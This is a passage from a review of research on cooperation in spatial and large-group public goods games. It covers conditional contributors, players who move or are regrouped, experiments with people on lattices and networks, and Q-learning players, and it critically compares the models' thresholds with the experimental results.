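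Mikkelsen and Bach varied group size on random networks, rings and imitations of social networks, usually with 300 players. Each player had its own probability of contributing, which it raised or lowered after comparing the average payoffs of the contributors and defectors it had met. They measured the highest ratio of cost to reward at which cooperation survived.

Larger groups did worse, even when two contributors were enough for a group of any size. The well-mixed formula gives a maximum ratio of 0.42 in groups of five, 0.39 in groups of nine and 0.38 in groups of 25, so it predicts that group size hardly matters beyond the smallest groups. In the simulations, the ratio kept falling as groups grew. Mikkelsen and Bach's explanation is that each player contributes less often in larger groups, so more groups fall short of two contributors by chance. If cooperation drops too low, the population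 slides into full defection and stays there. Because the reward to each member was the same in all groups, large groups were at a disadvantage when the required number of contributors grew with group size.

Most kinds of network also lowered cooperation compared with a well-mixed population, and rings with only local links lowered it most. This is the opposite of the death-birth result in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*. A likely reason is that players in that model copy a neighbour's strategy, which creates clusters of cooperators. Mikkelsen and Bach's players only adjust their own habits, so their model lacks the main source of spatial reciprocity.

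Other recent work on uneven returns has mostly not used lattices. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) lets groups switch between rising and falling returns as the population changes, but draws the groups at random. Llabrés and colleagues studied structured populations and found that networks in which a few players belong to very many groups promoted cooperation.

### Contributing only if others would

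Returns can also be uneven because of how players behave. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012), the benefit is proportional to the contributions, but some cooperators contribute only if enough of the other group members are cooperators. Defectors never contribute. A C₂ player, for example, contributes if at least two others are cooperators of any type, even if those two end up not contributing. In groups of five, the types run from C₀, who always contributes, to C₄, who contributes only if all four others are cooperators.

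The simulations used square lattices 180 to 720 sites wide, accumulated payoffs and the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. Adding one conditional type to C₀ and defectors lowered the survival threshold from its standard value of about 3.75, and the more cautious the added type, the lower the threshold. When C₀, C₄ and defectors each began with a third of the lattice, defectors died out even as r approached 1. With all six strategies and r = 1.05, defectors first eliminated C₀ to C₃, and C₄ then eliminated the defectors.

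The payoffs on a straight edge between C₄ players and defectors show why. A C₄ player on the edge belongs to five groups, four of which contain a defector. It contributes nothing in those four and earns r − 1 in the fifth. The neighboring defector earns nothing, because no C₄ player contributes to a group that includes it, so the C₄ player earns more whenever r is above 1. At r = 1.05 the difference is only 0.05, so the defector copies the C₄ player with probability 0.525 and the C₄ player copies the defector with probability 0.475, but this small bias always favors C₄.

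In the snapshots, this produced a thin layer of C₄ players who contributed in few or none of their groups, with active contributors behind them. The layer confined the defectors to rounded "bubbles", which shrank until they disappeared. Defectors inside a bubble had nobody to exploit. The late recovery of defectors seen in large groups could not happen here, because a lone defector among C₄ players earns nothing.

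Szolnoki and Perc estimate the survival threshold for a type that requires j willing partners as r = G − j. For C₀ in groups of five, the estimate is 5, well above the simulated value, so the formula captures the trend better than the values. For the most cautious type, it gives r = 1 at any group size. They state that the result is robust to group size, but all the simulations they present use groups of five.

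Larger groups would probably slow the process down. If half the players start as C₄ players and half as defectors, placed at random, one in 32 groups of five consists entirely of C₄ players. With groups of 25 and the equivalent strategy, the proportion is one in 34 million, so on most lattices nobody would contribute at first. Both strategies would earn nothing and spread by chance until a large enough cluster formed.

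The same reasoning casts doubt on Szolnoki and Perc's claim that this strategy cannot prevent the collapse of cooperation in a well-mixed population. A C₄ player never earns less than a defector in the same group, and it earns r − 1 whenever all five members are willing. If half the population is willing, this happens in 1 in 16 of its groups, which gives C₄ a small advantage even without a lattice. In groups of hundreds, the advantage would be too small to matter, and only clustering could make groups in which everyone is willing common.

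The strategy's success also depends on C₄ players recognising defectors before deciding. The model has no defectors who pretend to be willing. Such a defector would receive contributions from every C₄ player around it and have the same advantage as a defector in the standard game.

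## Players who move or are regrouped

When players stay in place on a lattice, a strategy that spreads by copying clusters around its source, so cooperators mostly have other cooperators nearby. One way to test how much this clustering matters is to keep the groups the same size but replace their members.

### New partners at every step

In the control mentioned earlier, Flores and colleagues gave players new random partners at every time step, and cooperators took over only when r was above G. Cooperators and defectors never coexisted, whereas with fixed neighbours both survived over a range of r below G on most lattices.

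The reason lies in how many cooperators each player meets. Suppose that only the focal group counts, and compare a cooperator that has A cooperating partners with a defector that has B. The cooperator earns more if

(r/G)(1 + A − B) > 1.

On a straight edge in groups of five, the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite it has one, so A − B is 2. With random partners, a player's strategy is unrelated to its partners' strategies, so a difference of 2 is as likely as a difference of −2. The table shows the outcomes for groups of five when half the population cooperates.

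| A − B | Probability | Who earns more, r between 2.5 and 5 | Who earns more, r just above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 36% | cooperator | cooperator |
| 0 | 27% | defector | cooperator |
| −1 or less | 36% | defector | defector |

The first and last rows cancel out, so which strategy spreads depends only on the middle row. When both players meet the same number of cooperators, the cooperator is ahead only if it gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, which requires r > G. This holds whatever the share of cooperators, so the favoured strategy keeps its advantage until the other disappears.

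The argument also holds for groups of any size. In Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, cooperators survived in groups of 301 at an r/G only a little above 0.24, but with new random partners at every step they would need an r/G above 1. The whole benefit of large groups in these simulations therefore depends on players staying near one another.

Cooperators do even worse if the two players being compared always belong to each other's groups. With focal-group payoffs, the defector gains as much from the cooperator's contribution as the cooperator does, so no r is high enough for cooperation to survive. But Flores and colleagues report that cooperation can survive above some finite r greater than G when players add up their payoffs from G games. If the two players meet only in the two groups centred on them, the break-even r is G²/(G − 2), or about 8.3 in groups of five.

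### Agents who choose new groups

Miszczak (2025) studied a more gradual kind of regrouping in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*. All players stay at their sites, but some, called roaming agents, each have a one-half chance of choosing a new group to play with after each round. The others keep the group they received at the start.

In the local version, a group consists of a player and randomly chosen von Neumann or Moore neighbours. Players copy someone from their own group, using the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. The lattice has 64 × 64 sites.

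Without roaming agents, cooperators dominated above r = 3.5 with von Neumann neighbourhoods and above r = 4.75 with Moore neighbourhoods. The groups are smaller than usual, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. If every selection of neighbours is equally likely, groups average three members with von Neumann neighbourhoods and five with Moore neighbourhoods, which puts the first threshold above the average group size and the second slightly below it.

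Roaming made little difference to these results. With Moore neighbourhoods, cooperation rose more slowly with r when 40 per cent of players roamed than when nobody did. When players updated one at a time instead of all at once, the effect of roaming was weaker, and it almost vanished for Moore neighbourhoods. Roaming mattered more when players always copied a partner with a higher payoff. The share of cooperators then increased only if some players roamed, perhaps because new partners changed payoff rankings that would otherwise have stayed the same.

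In the global version, players choose partners from the whole population. Each picks a random number of partners between 1 and K (here a maximum, not the noise), and others can pick it too, so it has about K + 1 partners on average. For K = 6 and K = 8, cooperation was higher with 10 per cent of players roaming than with none, but lower with 40 per cent. Miszczak elsewhere gives the helpful range as 10 to 50 per cent, so the upper limit of that range is uncertain.

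Miszczak also looked for the share of roaming agents at which 98 per cent cooperation required the lowest r. This share grew as K rose from 4 to 12 and was similar on lattices 16, 32 and 64 sites wide.

If no agents roam in the global version, the partnerships form a fixed random network, on which cooperators can still support one another. A few roaming agents may help cooperation spread across this network, but many make the population more like the random-group control. Miszczak concludes that meeting new partners improves cooperation. The simulations support this for moderate roaming across the whole population, but not for roaming among lattice neighbours under the Fermi rule. They are also weak evidence about large groups, because Miszczak did not treat group size as a main variable.

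### Empty sites

Players can move around a lattice only if some sites are empty, and empty sites affect cooperation even when nobody moves. In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) removed players at random from a square lattice and kept the rest in place, playing in groups of up to five. Cooperation did best when players occupied about 62 per cent of the sites.

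The best density for cooperation on the square lattice was just above the percolation threshold of 59 per cent, the density at which occupied sites first form a connected network across a large lattice. At lower densities, gaps isolate clusters of cooperators, and at higher densities, defectors break the clusters up. The triangular lattice supports this explanation, since its percolation threshold is 50 per cent and its best density was about 55 per cent.

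However, empty sites also shrink the groups, and Wang and colleagues divided r by five at every density. At the best density, with 62 per cent of sites occupied, a player's games have about 3.75 members on average. Cooperators need r = 3.75 to survive on a full lattice. With the same r at the best density, a contributor gets back about as much as it puts in, so the dilemma almost disappears. Part of the benefit of empty sites therefore comes from smaller groups.

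### Moving at random

In *Velocity-enhanced Cooperation of Moving Agents playing Public Goods Games*, Cardillo, Meloni and colleagues (2012) let 1,000 agents move on a continuous plane instead of a lattice. At every time step, each agent moved a fixed distance in a random direction. It then played with everyone within a distance of 1, in groups that averaged about seven members, and could copy a neighbour with a higher payoff.

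At r = 5.75, slow movement produced more cooperation than no movement. Cooperation peaked at a step length of about 0.02 and disappeared above about 0.1. With steps of 0.1, an agent typically needs 100 time steps to travel as far as the radius of its group, so even fairly slow mixing destroyed cooperation. At this speed, cooperators needed an r of about 7, the average group size, as in the random-group control.

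Cardillo and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise. Cooperators have to move to find one another, but they also have to stay together long enough for a cluster to grow.

### Leaving defectors

*Leaving bads provides better outcome than approaching goods in a social dilemma* (Xiao, Chen and Szolnoki, 2020) used nearly the same set-up to compare random movement with movement towards neighbouring cooperators, away from neighbouring defectors, or in a direction that combined the two. Cooperators and defectors followed the same rule. The outcomes below are for r = 5.75 and steps of 0.1, the speed at which random movement eliminates cooperation.

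| Movement | What happened to cooperators |
|---|---|
| Random | early patches broke up and cooperators died out |
| Towards cooperators | no clusters formed and cooperators soon died out |
| Both motives equally strong | a cluster formed, but it was too small and shrank |
| Away from defectors | patches merged into one compact cluster, which took over |

Moving toward cooperators fails because defectors do it too. When everyone moves away from defectors, cooperators have no reason to leave one another, but they do leave the defectors who could exploit them. This was the only rule under which the average number of defectors around a cooperator fell over time. But cooperation declined under every rule as players moved faster.

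A simpler rule for moving also supports cooperation on a square lattice. In *Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012), players play a threshold game in groups of up to nine and may lose what remains of their endowments if their group contributes too little. The greater this risk, the more likely a player is to move to a random adjacent empty site. Clusters of defectors break up because their groups fail, while cooperators in successful groups stay where they are.

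With 30 per cent of sites occupied, this rule always led to more cooperation than moving at a fixed rate, and high fixed rates were especially harmful. The successful cooperators were often thinly spread instead of packed together. A defector who joined a thinly spread group could push the group below its target and so lose their own income, which also kept defectors in check in the earlier threshold games.

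*When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2022) used the standard public goods game on a 400 × 400 lattice, with groups of at most five. Each player was a cooperator or a defector, and either stationary or mobile. Mobile players moved to a random empty site next to them if fewer than half of their neighbours cooperated, or if they had no neighbours. They paid a fee of 0.08 for this ability whether or not they moved.

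The effect of mobility depended on how many sites were occupied. At 25 per cent occupancy, stationary players were stuck on small islands where one strategy or the other had won by chance, and about half of them cooperated almost regardless of r. Mobile players spread cooperation between islands and raised the level of cooperation considerably, even at low r. Some isolated islands of stationary defectors remained.

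At 65 per cent occupancy and low r, mobile players reduced cooperation. Lee and colleagues attribute this to players clumping together, which broke the connections through which cooperation could spread. But clumping also made the dilemma harder by enlarging the groups. At r = 3.4, the proportion of neighbouring site pairs that were both occupied rose from 0.42 to 0.60. The average focal group grew from 3.6 members to about 4.7, so the return on each contributed unit fell from about 0.94 to 0.72.

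The advantage of being able to move can also be temporary. At 65 per cent occupancy and r = 4, mobile cooperators at first resisted defectors better than stationary ones did. Once defectors had become rare, stationary cooperators began to replace the mobile ones because they didn't pay the fee for mobility.

### Group size when players move

Most of these studies provide little evidence on whether larger groups help mobile players. Lee and colleagues used groups of at most five and Chen and colleagues used groups of at most nine, and in both studies group size varied only with the number of nearby players. When Xiao and colleagues compared the movement rules, groups averaged about seven members. They also varied the distance within which agents played, but kept r at 5.75, so the per-capita return fell as groups grew.

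Cardillo and colleagues varied the same distance, with a step length of 0.01, and compared the results by r/G. As groups grew, the r/G needed for cooperation first fell and then rose towards 1. On Szolnoki and Perc's fixed lattice, by contrast, the threshold kept falling up to groups of 445 when players added up payoffs from all their groups. The two studies are hard to compare because 1,000 agents are too few for very large groups to remain local, and Cardillo and colleagues did not repeat the test with stationary agents.

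They attribute the best group size to percolation, which they place at an average of two neighbours and a radius of about 1.77. By their formula, two neighbours correspond to a radius of 0.56. A radius of 1.77 gives about 20 neighbours, far more than their criterion requires for the network to become connected. If cooperation did best near 1.77, as they report, percolation does not explain it.

In *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, Kroumi (2025) derived a formula for any group size under weak selection. The population lives on many islands, and groups form at random within each one. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their success, and some offspring migrate to a random island. If cooperators and defectors migrate equally often, a lone cooperator is favoured only when r > G, so dividing the population into islands does not by itself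 help cooperators.

Kroumi then let cooperators' offspring migrate more often when there were more defectors on their island. The extra migration is proportional to (1 − y)^γ, where y is the island's share of cooperators. A low γ means that even a few defectors prompt many to leave. When other migration is rare, the threshold becomes

r*/G = 1 − a(2 − γ) / [3γ(γ + 1)],

where a is the strength of the response relative to the cost of contributing. With a = 1, the threshold is 0.83 for γ = 1 but 1.03 for γ = 3. Leaving therefore helps only if cooperators respond to small numbers of defectors. With frequent migration by everyone, the threshold returns to 1.

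Kroumi concludes that larger groups make cooperation harder, which is true if difficulty is measured by the required r. But G does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so when players leave defectors, the required r/G falls by the same amount in groups of five as in groups of 301.

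## Experiments with people in large groups and on lattices

In simulations, giving players new partners at every step removes the benefit of a lattice. Experiments with people have also compared fixed and changing partners, mostly in two-player games that each person plays with four or eight neighbours. Other experiments have tested public goods games in groups of up to 100 people, but without a lattice. The evidence on large groups and on space therefore comes almost entirely from separate studies.

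### Groups of 4 to 100

Szolnoki and Perc were partly motivated by *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), which reports 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, each student divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid one cent per token, and a group account, which paid every group member a fraction of a cent per token. That fraction, the per-capita return r/G, was 0.30 or 0.75 in most groups.

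Laboratories could not seat 100 people, so most groups played over several days. Students logged in once per round and earned extra credit towards their course grade instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round contributed nothing by default.

At a per-capita return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. The larger groups also contributed about as much at 0.30 as at 0.75, while the smaller ones contributed more at the higher return. Isaac and Walker (1988) had earlier compared only groups of 4 and 10 in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. Groups of 10 contributed less than groups of 4 when the per-capita return fell as the group grew, but group size alone had no significant effect.

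In the later rounds of the 1994 experiments, 35 to 45 per cent of students in groups of 100 failed to enter a decision, compared with up to 60 per cent in groups of four at the low return. The larger groups may therefore have contributed more partly because of which students kept logging in. This can't explain the whole difference, because three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session, also at a return of 0.30, contributed even more than the groups playing for extra credit.

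The design also allows comparisons at equal r, because several combinations of group size and return give the same synergy factor.

| Synergy factor r | Smaller group | Larger group | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | G = 4, r/G = 0.30 | G = 40, r/G = 0.03 | low in both |
| 3 | G = 4, r/G = 0.75 | G = 10, r/G = 0.30 | higher in the smaller group |
| 30 | G = 40, r/G = 0.75 | G = 100, r/G = 0.30 | no discernible difference |

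Larger groups did no better than smaller ones at equal r, and sometimes did worse, but they did as well or better at equal r/G. The effect of group size on people therefore depends on whether r or r/G is held fixed, as it does in the lattice simulations.

### Later experiments with large groups

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups fail to provide public goods because nobody notices what one member contributes. In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues object that returns of 0.30 and 0.75 are too high to test his claim. They linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash, and used returns as low as 0.02. For each combination in the table, eight groups played ten rounds.

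| Group size G | r/G | r | First round | Last round | Average | (r − 1)/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 0.125 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% | 0.030 |

The percentages are shares of the money players could have contributed. Increasing group size from 60 to 100 at the same return raised the average contribution by two or three percentage points, while doubling the return raised it by about nine. At r = 2, groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of eight.

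Weimann and colleagues explain the pattern by how obvious it is that everyone gains if everyone contributes. They measure this by the difference between r/G and 1/G, the return at which contributing stops benefiting the group. The difference equals (r − 1)/G, the group's net gain from one contributed unit divided by its size. They expect contributions to rise with this measure, but at a decreasing rate. After proposing this explanation, they ran eight more combinations, with groups of 20 to 60, and report that the results supported it.

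The measure also fits most of the 1994 results. At a return of 0.30, it rises from 0.05 in groups of four to 0.20 in groups of ten and 0.29 in groups of 100. At a return of 0.75, it is already 0.50 in groups of four, so group size should matter less. In groups of 40 with a return of 0.03, it is only 0.005, and those groups contributed little.

Two other studies also found that larger groups cooperated more. In one of them, *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population for groups of 10, 40 and 100, with a return of 0.30. Making the group ten times larger raised efficiency by 10 per cent.

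Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, had the same people make decisions in groups of different sizes, from 5 to 40. The benefit of full cooperation grew with group size up to 10 or 20 members, then stayed constant. Cooperation kept rising with group size, although the researchers had expected it to peak near the point where the benefit levelled off. They estimated that the odds of a person cooperating were about 80 per cent higher in groups of 40 than in groups of 5. About half the participants always defected, and just under a tenth always cooperated.

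This last result could reflect a decline in cooperation over time rather than an effect of group size, because the sessions took place every two weeks, starting with groups of 40 and ending with groups of five. The participants who dropped out had cooperated about as often as those who stayed, so dropout would not explain such a decline, but those who stayed may have become less cooperative.

### Agreement without the same mechanism

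Szolnoki and Perc write that their simulations support the findings of Isaac and colleagues. Both teams found that large groups can do better at a low per-capita return, but the experiments with people had no lattice. Each person belonged to a single group, and everyone in it shared equally in every contribution. In the model, this corresponds to one group covering the whole lattice, so spatial reciprocity cannot explain why these people contributed.

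The people in these experiments also could not copy successful members of their group, as players in the model do, because they did not know who had earned the most. In the 1994 experiments, the computer showed students their own earnings and the group's total contribution. Weimann and colleagues told players only the average contribution, and Pereda and colleagues gave no feedback until the last session had ended.

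Isaac and colleagues suggest instead that people contribute now in the hope that others will contribute later. At a return of 0.30, a student loses 0.70 on each contributed token. The student recovers this loss if the other members contribute 2.33 tokens between them, which is 0.78 each in a group of four but 0.02 each in a group of 100. The hope may therefore seem more realistic in a large group.

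Longer games gave this idea some support. In groups of ten with a return of 0.30, contributions fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent over 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19.2 per cent over 60 rounds. They fell more slowly when more rounds remained, as expected if people were thinking ahead. But one student's tokens hardly change the total in a group of 100, so the others seem unlikely to notice the signal. People also contributed in the final round, when no signal could bring a reward.

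### Fixed neighbours against shuffled neighbours

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 students in groups of 16 on 4 × 4 lattices with periodic edges. In each of 25 rounds, students played the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, choosing one action for all four games. The payoff per game was €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator, €0.10 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating against a defector. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the experimenters moved everyone to a random site before each round.

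Cooperation began at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with shuffled ones, then tended to fall in both treatments. The researchers found no significant difference between the two over the course of the game and saw no stable clusters of cooperators.

A 4 × 4 lattice leaves little room for clusters, and shuffled players still had a 4 in 15 chance of meeting any particular person again. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore used a 13 × 13 lattice, on which 169 people each played with eight neighbours. They copied Nowak and May's set-up as closely as they could, paying 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise.

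| Part of the experiment | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Later cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 47 | over 50% | about 20% |
| Shuffled every round | 60 | about 20% | about 20% |
| Fixed neighbours, new positions | 58 | 32% | about 20% |

Fixed neighbours produced more cooperation at first, but the advantage disappeared. In the first part, this took about 25 rounds. The same people played all three parts in order, so the shuffled part is not a proper control, as Gallotti and Grujić (2018) point out in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*. Its players had already watched cooperation decline, and the 20 per cent may partly reflect that experience.

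*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations of players who behaved as people had on this lattice. Population structure neither helped nor harmed their cooperation compared with a well-mixed population. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes an experiment the same team then ran with people. On a 25 × 25 lattice, 625 people had four neighbours each, while another 604 played on a network in which people had between 2 and 16. Over 52 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60 to about 35 per cent in both groups.

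### What people copy

Grujić and colleagues found little evidence that people on the 13 × 13 lattice imitated success. More than 70 per cent of choices matched the action of the most successful person nearby, but with only two actions available, many choices will match by chance. When the researchers randomly moved players to new positions in the data a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices, matches were about as common. None of the participants said in the questionnaire that they had copied the best neighbour. When the researchers simulated that rule on the same lattice, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, never near the observed level.

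People responded instead to what their neighbours had done. Most were what Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they paid little attention to their neighbours or became slightly less likely to cooperate as more neighbours did so. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players fitted this description, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. *Predicting human cooperation* (2024) fits a model of decision-making to these data.

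Traulsen and colleagues found more evidence of imitation. The chance that a student switched to the other action rose with the payoff advantage of the highest-earning neighbour using it. They fitted a Fermi rule to the choices and estimated the noise K at about €0.83, roughly twice the €0.40 a student paid to cooperate with four neighbours. In Szolnoki and Perc's simulated groups of 301, at a return of 0.24, K was only 13 per cent of a cooperator's net cost. The students therefore followed payoffs much less reliably than the simulated players did.

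The students also changed their actions when no neighbour had a different action to copy, which cannot happen in the standard lattice model. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, although this figure comes from only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, based on 1,400 cases.

Spontaneous changes of strategy are a serious problem for clusters of cooperators. If five neighbouring cooperators each defect independently with probability 0.28, the chance that all five still cooperate in the next round is only 19 per cent. A steady supply of new defectors would probably do even more damage in large groups on a lattice, where a lone defector does very well and players far away can copy it.

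Traulsen and colleagues simulated imitation with a similar amount of random choice, and the results for fixed and shuffled neighbours were almost identical. The share of choices that imitation could not explain fell by about 4 per cent per round, so people might eventually settle into steadier behaviour. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the study, suggests that exploration may prevent spatial cooperation for as long as experiments can run. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found that people changed their actions in the same way with and without fixed neighbours, so the similar levels of cooperation do not come from two different ways of deciding.

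Hiding other people's earnings is a more direct test of copying. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Everyone saw their four neighbours' actions, but only 80 people saw those neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent in both conditions. However, when a neighbour had earned much more, people who could see the earnings were more likely to switch to that neighbour's action than people who could not.

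This is the best evidence here that payoffs influence people's choices on a lattice. It doesn't prove that people deliberately imitate success, since, as Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge, a large difference in earnings might instead provoke an emotional reaction. Their statistical tests also treat every decision as independent, although each person made about 50, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Defectors usually earned more, so copying did not help cooperation, and people who could see earnings cooperated slightly less.

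### When a fixed network helped

One experiment did find a lasting benefit. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, used the rule from Ohtsuki and colleagues that a network favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k. Cooperation was high and stable when this condition held, but declined when it did not or when the experimenters shuffled the players.

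Most of the experiments without a benefit used lower returns. Grujić and Lenaerts extend the ratio b/c to any prisoner's dilemma as

(R + T − S − P) / (T + P − R − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The payoffs in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment give a ratio of 3 with four neighbours, and those on the 13 × 13 lattice give 5.7 with eight. Both fall short of the condition, so the rule predicted no benefit in either case.

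Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a ratio of 5, above their four neighbours, and expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. They regard the 30 to 40 per cent they observed as evidence against the condition. But b/c > k is an approximation for large populations. Under the same assumptions, the exact requirement for N players is

b/c > (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

| Experiment | Players per lattice | Neighbours k | Actual ratio | Ratio required for this many players |
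|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

With only 16 players, the 2020 experiment also failed to meet the condition, so its result does not contradict the theory. The result from the 25 × 25 lattice is harder to reconcile with it. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, the lattice's payoffs met the condition, and with 625 players the exact requirement is barely above 4, but cooperation fell to about 35 per cent. The rule from Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore does not reliably predict when people will cooperate, which is unsurprising given that it assumes they copy successful neighbours.

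Fixed networks might also help people cooperate without any copying, because they deal with the same neighbours repeatedly and cooperating today can persuade a neighbour to cooperate tomorrow. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) proposes this kind of direct reciprocity as an explanation for cooperation on networks, noting that people in the large experiments had not copied better-earning neighbours. Direct reciprocity would also explain why high returns matter, because they make a neighbour's future cooperation worth more. Shuffling ends repeated dealings as well as breaking up clusters, so a comparison between fixed and shuffled players cannot separate direct reciprocity from spatial reciprocity.

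Repeated interaction does not always keep cooperation high. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), groups began with an average of 69.5 per cent cooperation, but those on a fixed network had dropped to 42.8 per cent by round 15. Cooperation ended higher in groups whose members could change whom they were linked to.

### A public goods game on networks

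Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, came closer to the models of group games. They recruited people online to play ten-round games on networks of 24 people, each with five neighbours. Each contribution benefited the contributor and their neighbours equally. This is a public goods game with groups of six in which only the focal group counts.

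The experimenters kept everyone's partners fixed throughout and compared five networks that looked the same to each player but differed in how the neighbours were linked to one another. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were linked, to a random network in which only 9 per cent of the possible links between neighbours existed. Fixed partners made direct reciprocity possible on all five networks, so any difference between them had to come from their structure.

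Average contributions declined similarly on every network and did not differ significantly between networks in any round. Each network had only three to eight runs with human players alone, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it does not support the idea that people contribute more when their neighbours are also one another's neighbours, although this overlap protects cooperators in the lattice models.

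Suri and Watts then replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People gave more when next to a full contributor and less when next to a non-contributor. Links between neighbours made their contributions more alike by raising some and lowering others, so they did not raise the average.

In another set of games, the four full contributors sat in two adjacent pairs. People with two of them as neighbours gave less than people with one, apparently because they were tempted to exploit so much generosity. People two steps away gave no more than usual. Both results weigh against cooperation through clusters, which depends on cooperators continuing to contribute when surrounded by other cooperators and on cooperation spreading outward.

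These networks were not lattices, and all the groups had six members, so the experiment did not test the effect of group size. A direct test would place people on a lattice, let them earn from every group they belong to, and compare group sizes at the same r/G, with and without links between neighbours' groups. With five-by-five groups, each person would share groups with 80 others, so the lattice would need several hundred players. Online experiments can be that large. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) ran public goods games in which up to 1,000 people played at once and made decisions daily.

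## Learning programs in place of imitators

Clusters of cooperators grow in the lattice models because players copy neighbours with higher payoffs, which people in the experiments rarely did. Some researchers have therefore replaced the imitators with reinforcement learning programs, which learn from their own payoffs without needing information about their neighbours' payoffs. If defecting gives such a program a higher payoff, it tends to defect, even inside a cluster of cooperators who all have higher payoffs than the defectors outside.

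The immediate incentive is the same everywhere on the lattice. A player who contributes in all of its groups gives up G units and gets back r from those contributions, so contributing raises its immediate payoff only when r exceeds the well-mixed threshold, r = G. Below that threshold, a learner has a reason to contribute only if its contribution affects what others do later.

### One update of Q-learning

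Q-learning keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation that a player can recognise. After every round, the player updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Their players distinguished three situations: more contributors than defectors among their four nearest neighbours, equal numbers of each, or fewer contributors than defectors.

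Suppose that r = 3, that most of a player's neighbours have just defected, and that its estimates for this situation are 2.00 for contributing and 2.05 for defecting. (These estimates are invented.) It would normally defect, but it makes one decision in a hundred at random, and this time it contributes. Two neighbours contribute too, so the player earns 3 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.8. Its neighbours are now evenly split, a situation for which its best estimate is 3.0. The new estimate for contributing is

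0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 3.0) = 2.15.

The player will now usually contribute when most of its neighbours defect, although defecting would have earned it 0.4 more in that round. With γ = 0, the same experience would have lowered the estimate to 1.88. The update is also the same whether or not the contribution caused the improvement that came with it.

### Cooperation without clusters

Zheng and colleagues placed these learners on a 100 × 100 lattice in groups of five and rewarded each with the payoff from only its focal group. Cooperation appeared at r of about 3.29, compared with 4.59 for players who copied neighbours under the Fermi rule. Cooperation failed when learners gave little weight to the future or quickly forgot the past.

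The cooperators ended up scattered evenly across the lattice, with no visible clusters. Zheng and colleagues explain that a player with four defecting neighbours loses by contributing and earns nothing by defecting. Players who look ahead sometimes contribute while one neighbour still does, to avoid ending up in that position. This resembles direct reciprocity, which depends on lasting partners rather than clusters and might explain cooperation among people on fixed networks. But the study has no control with random or shuffled partners, so it doesn't show whether fixed places helped cooperation.

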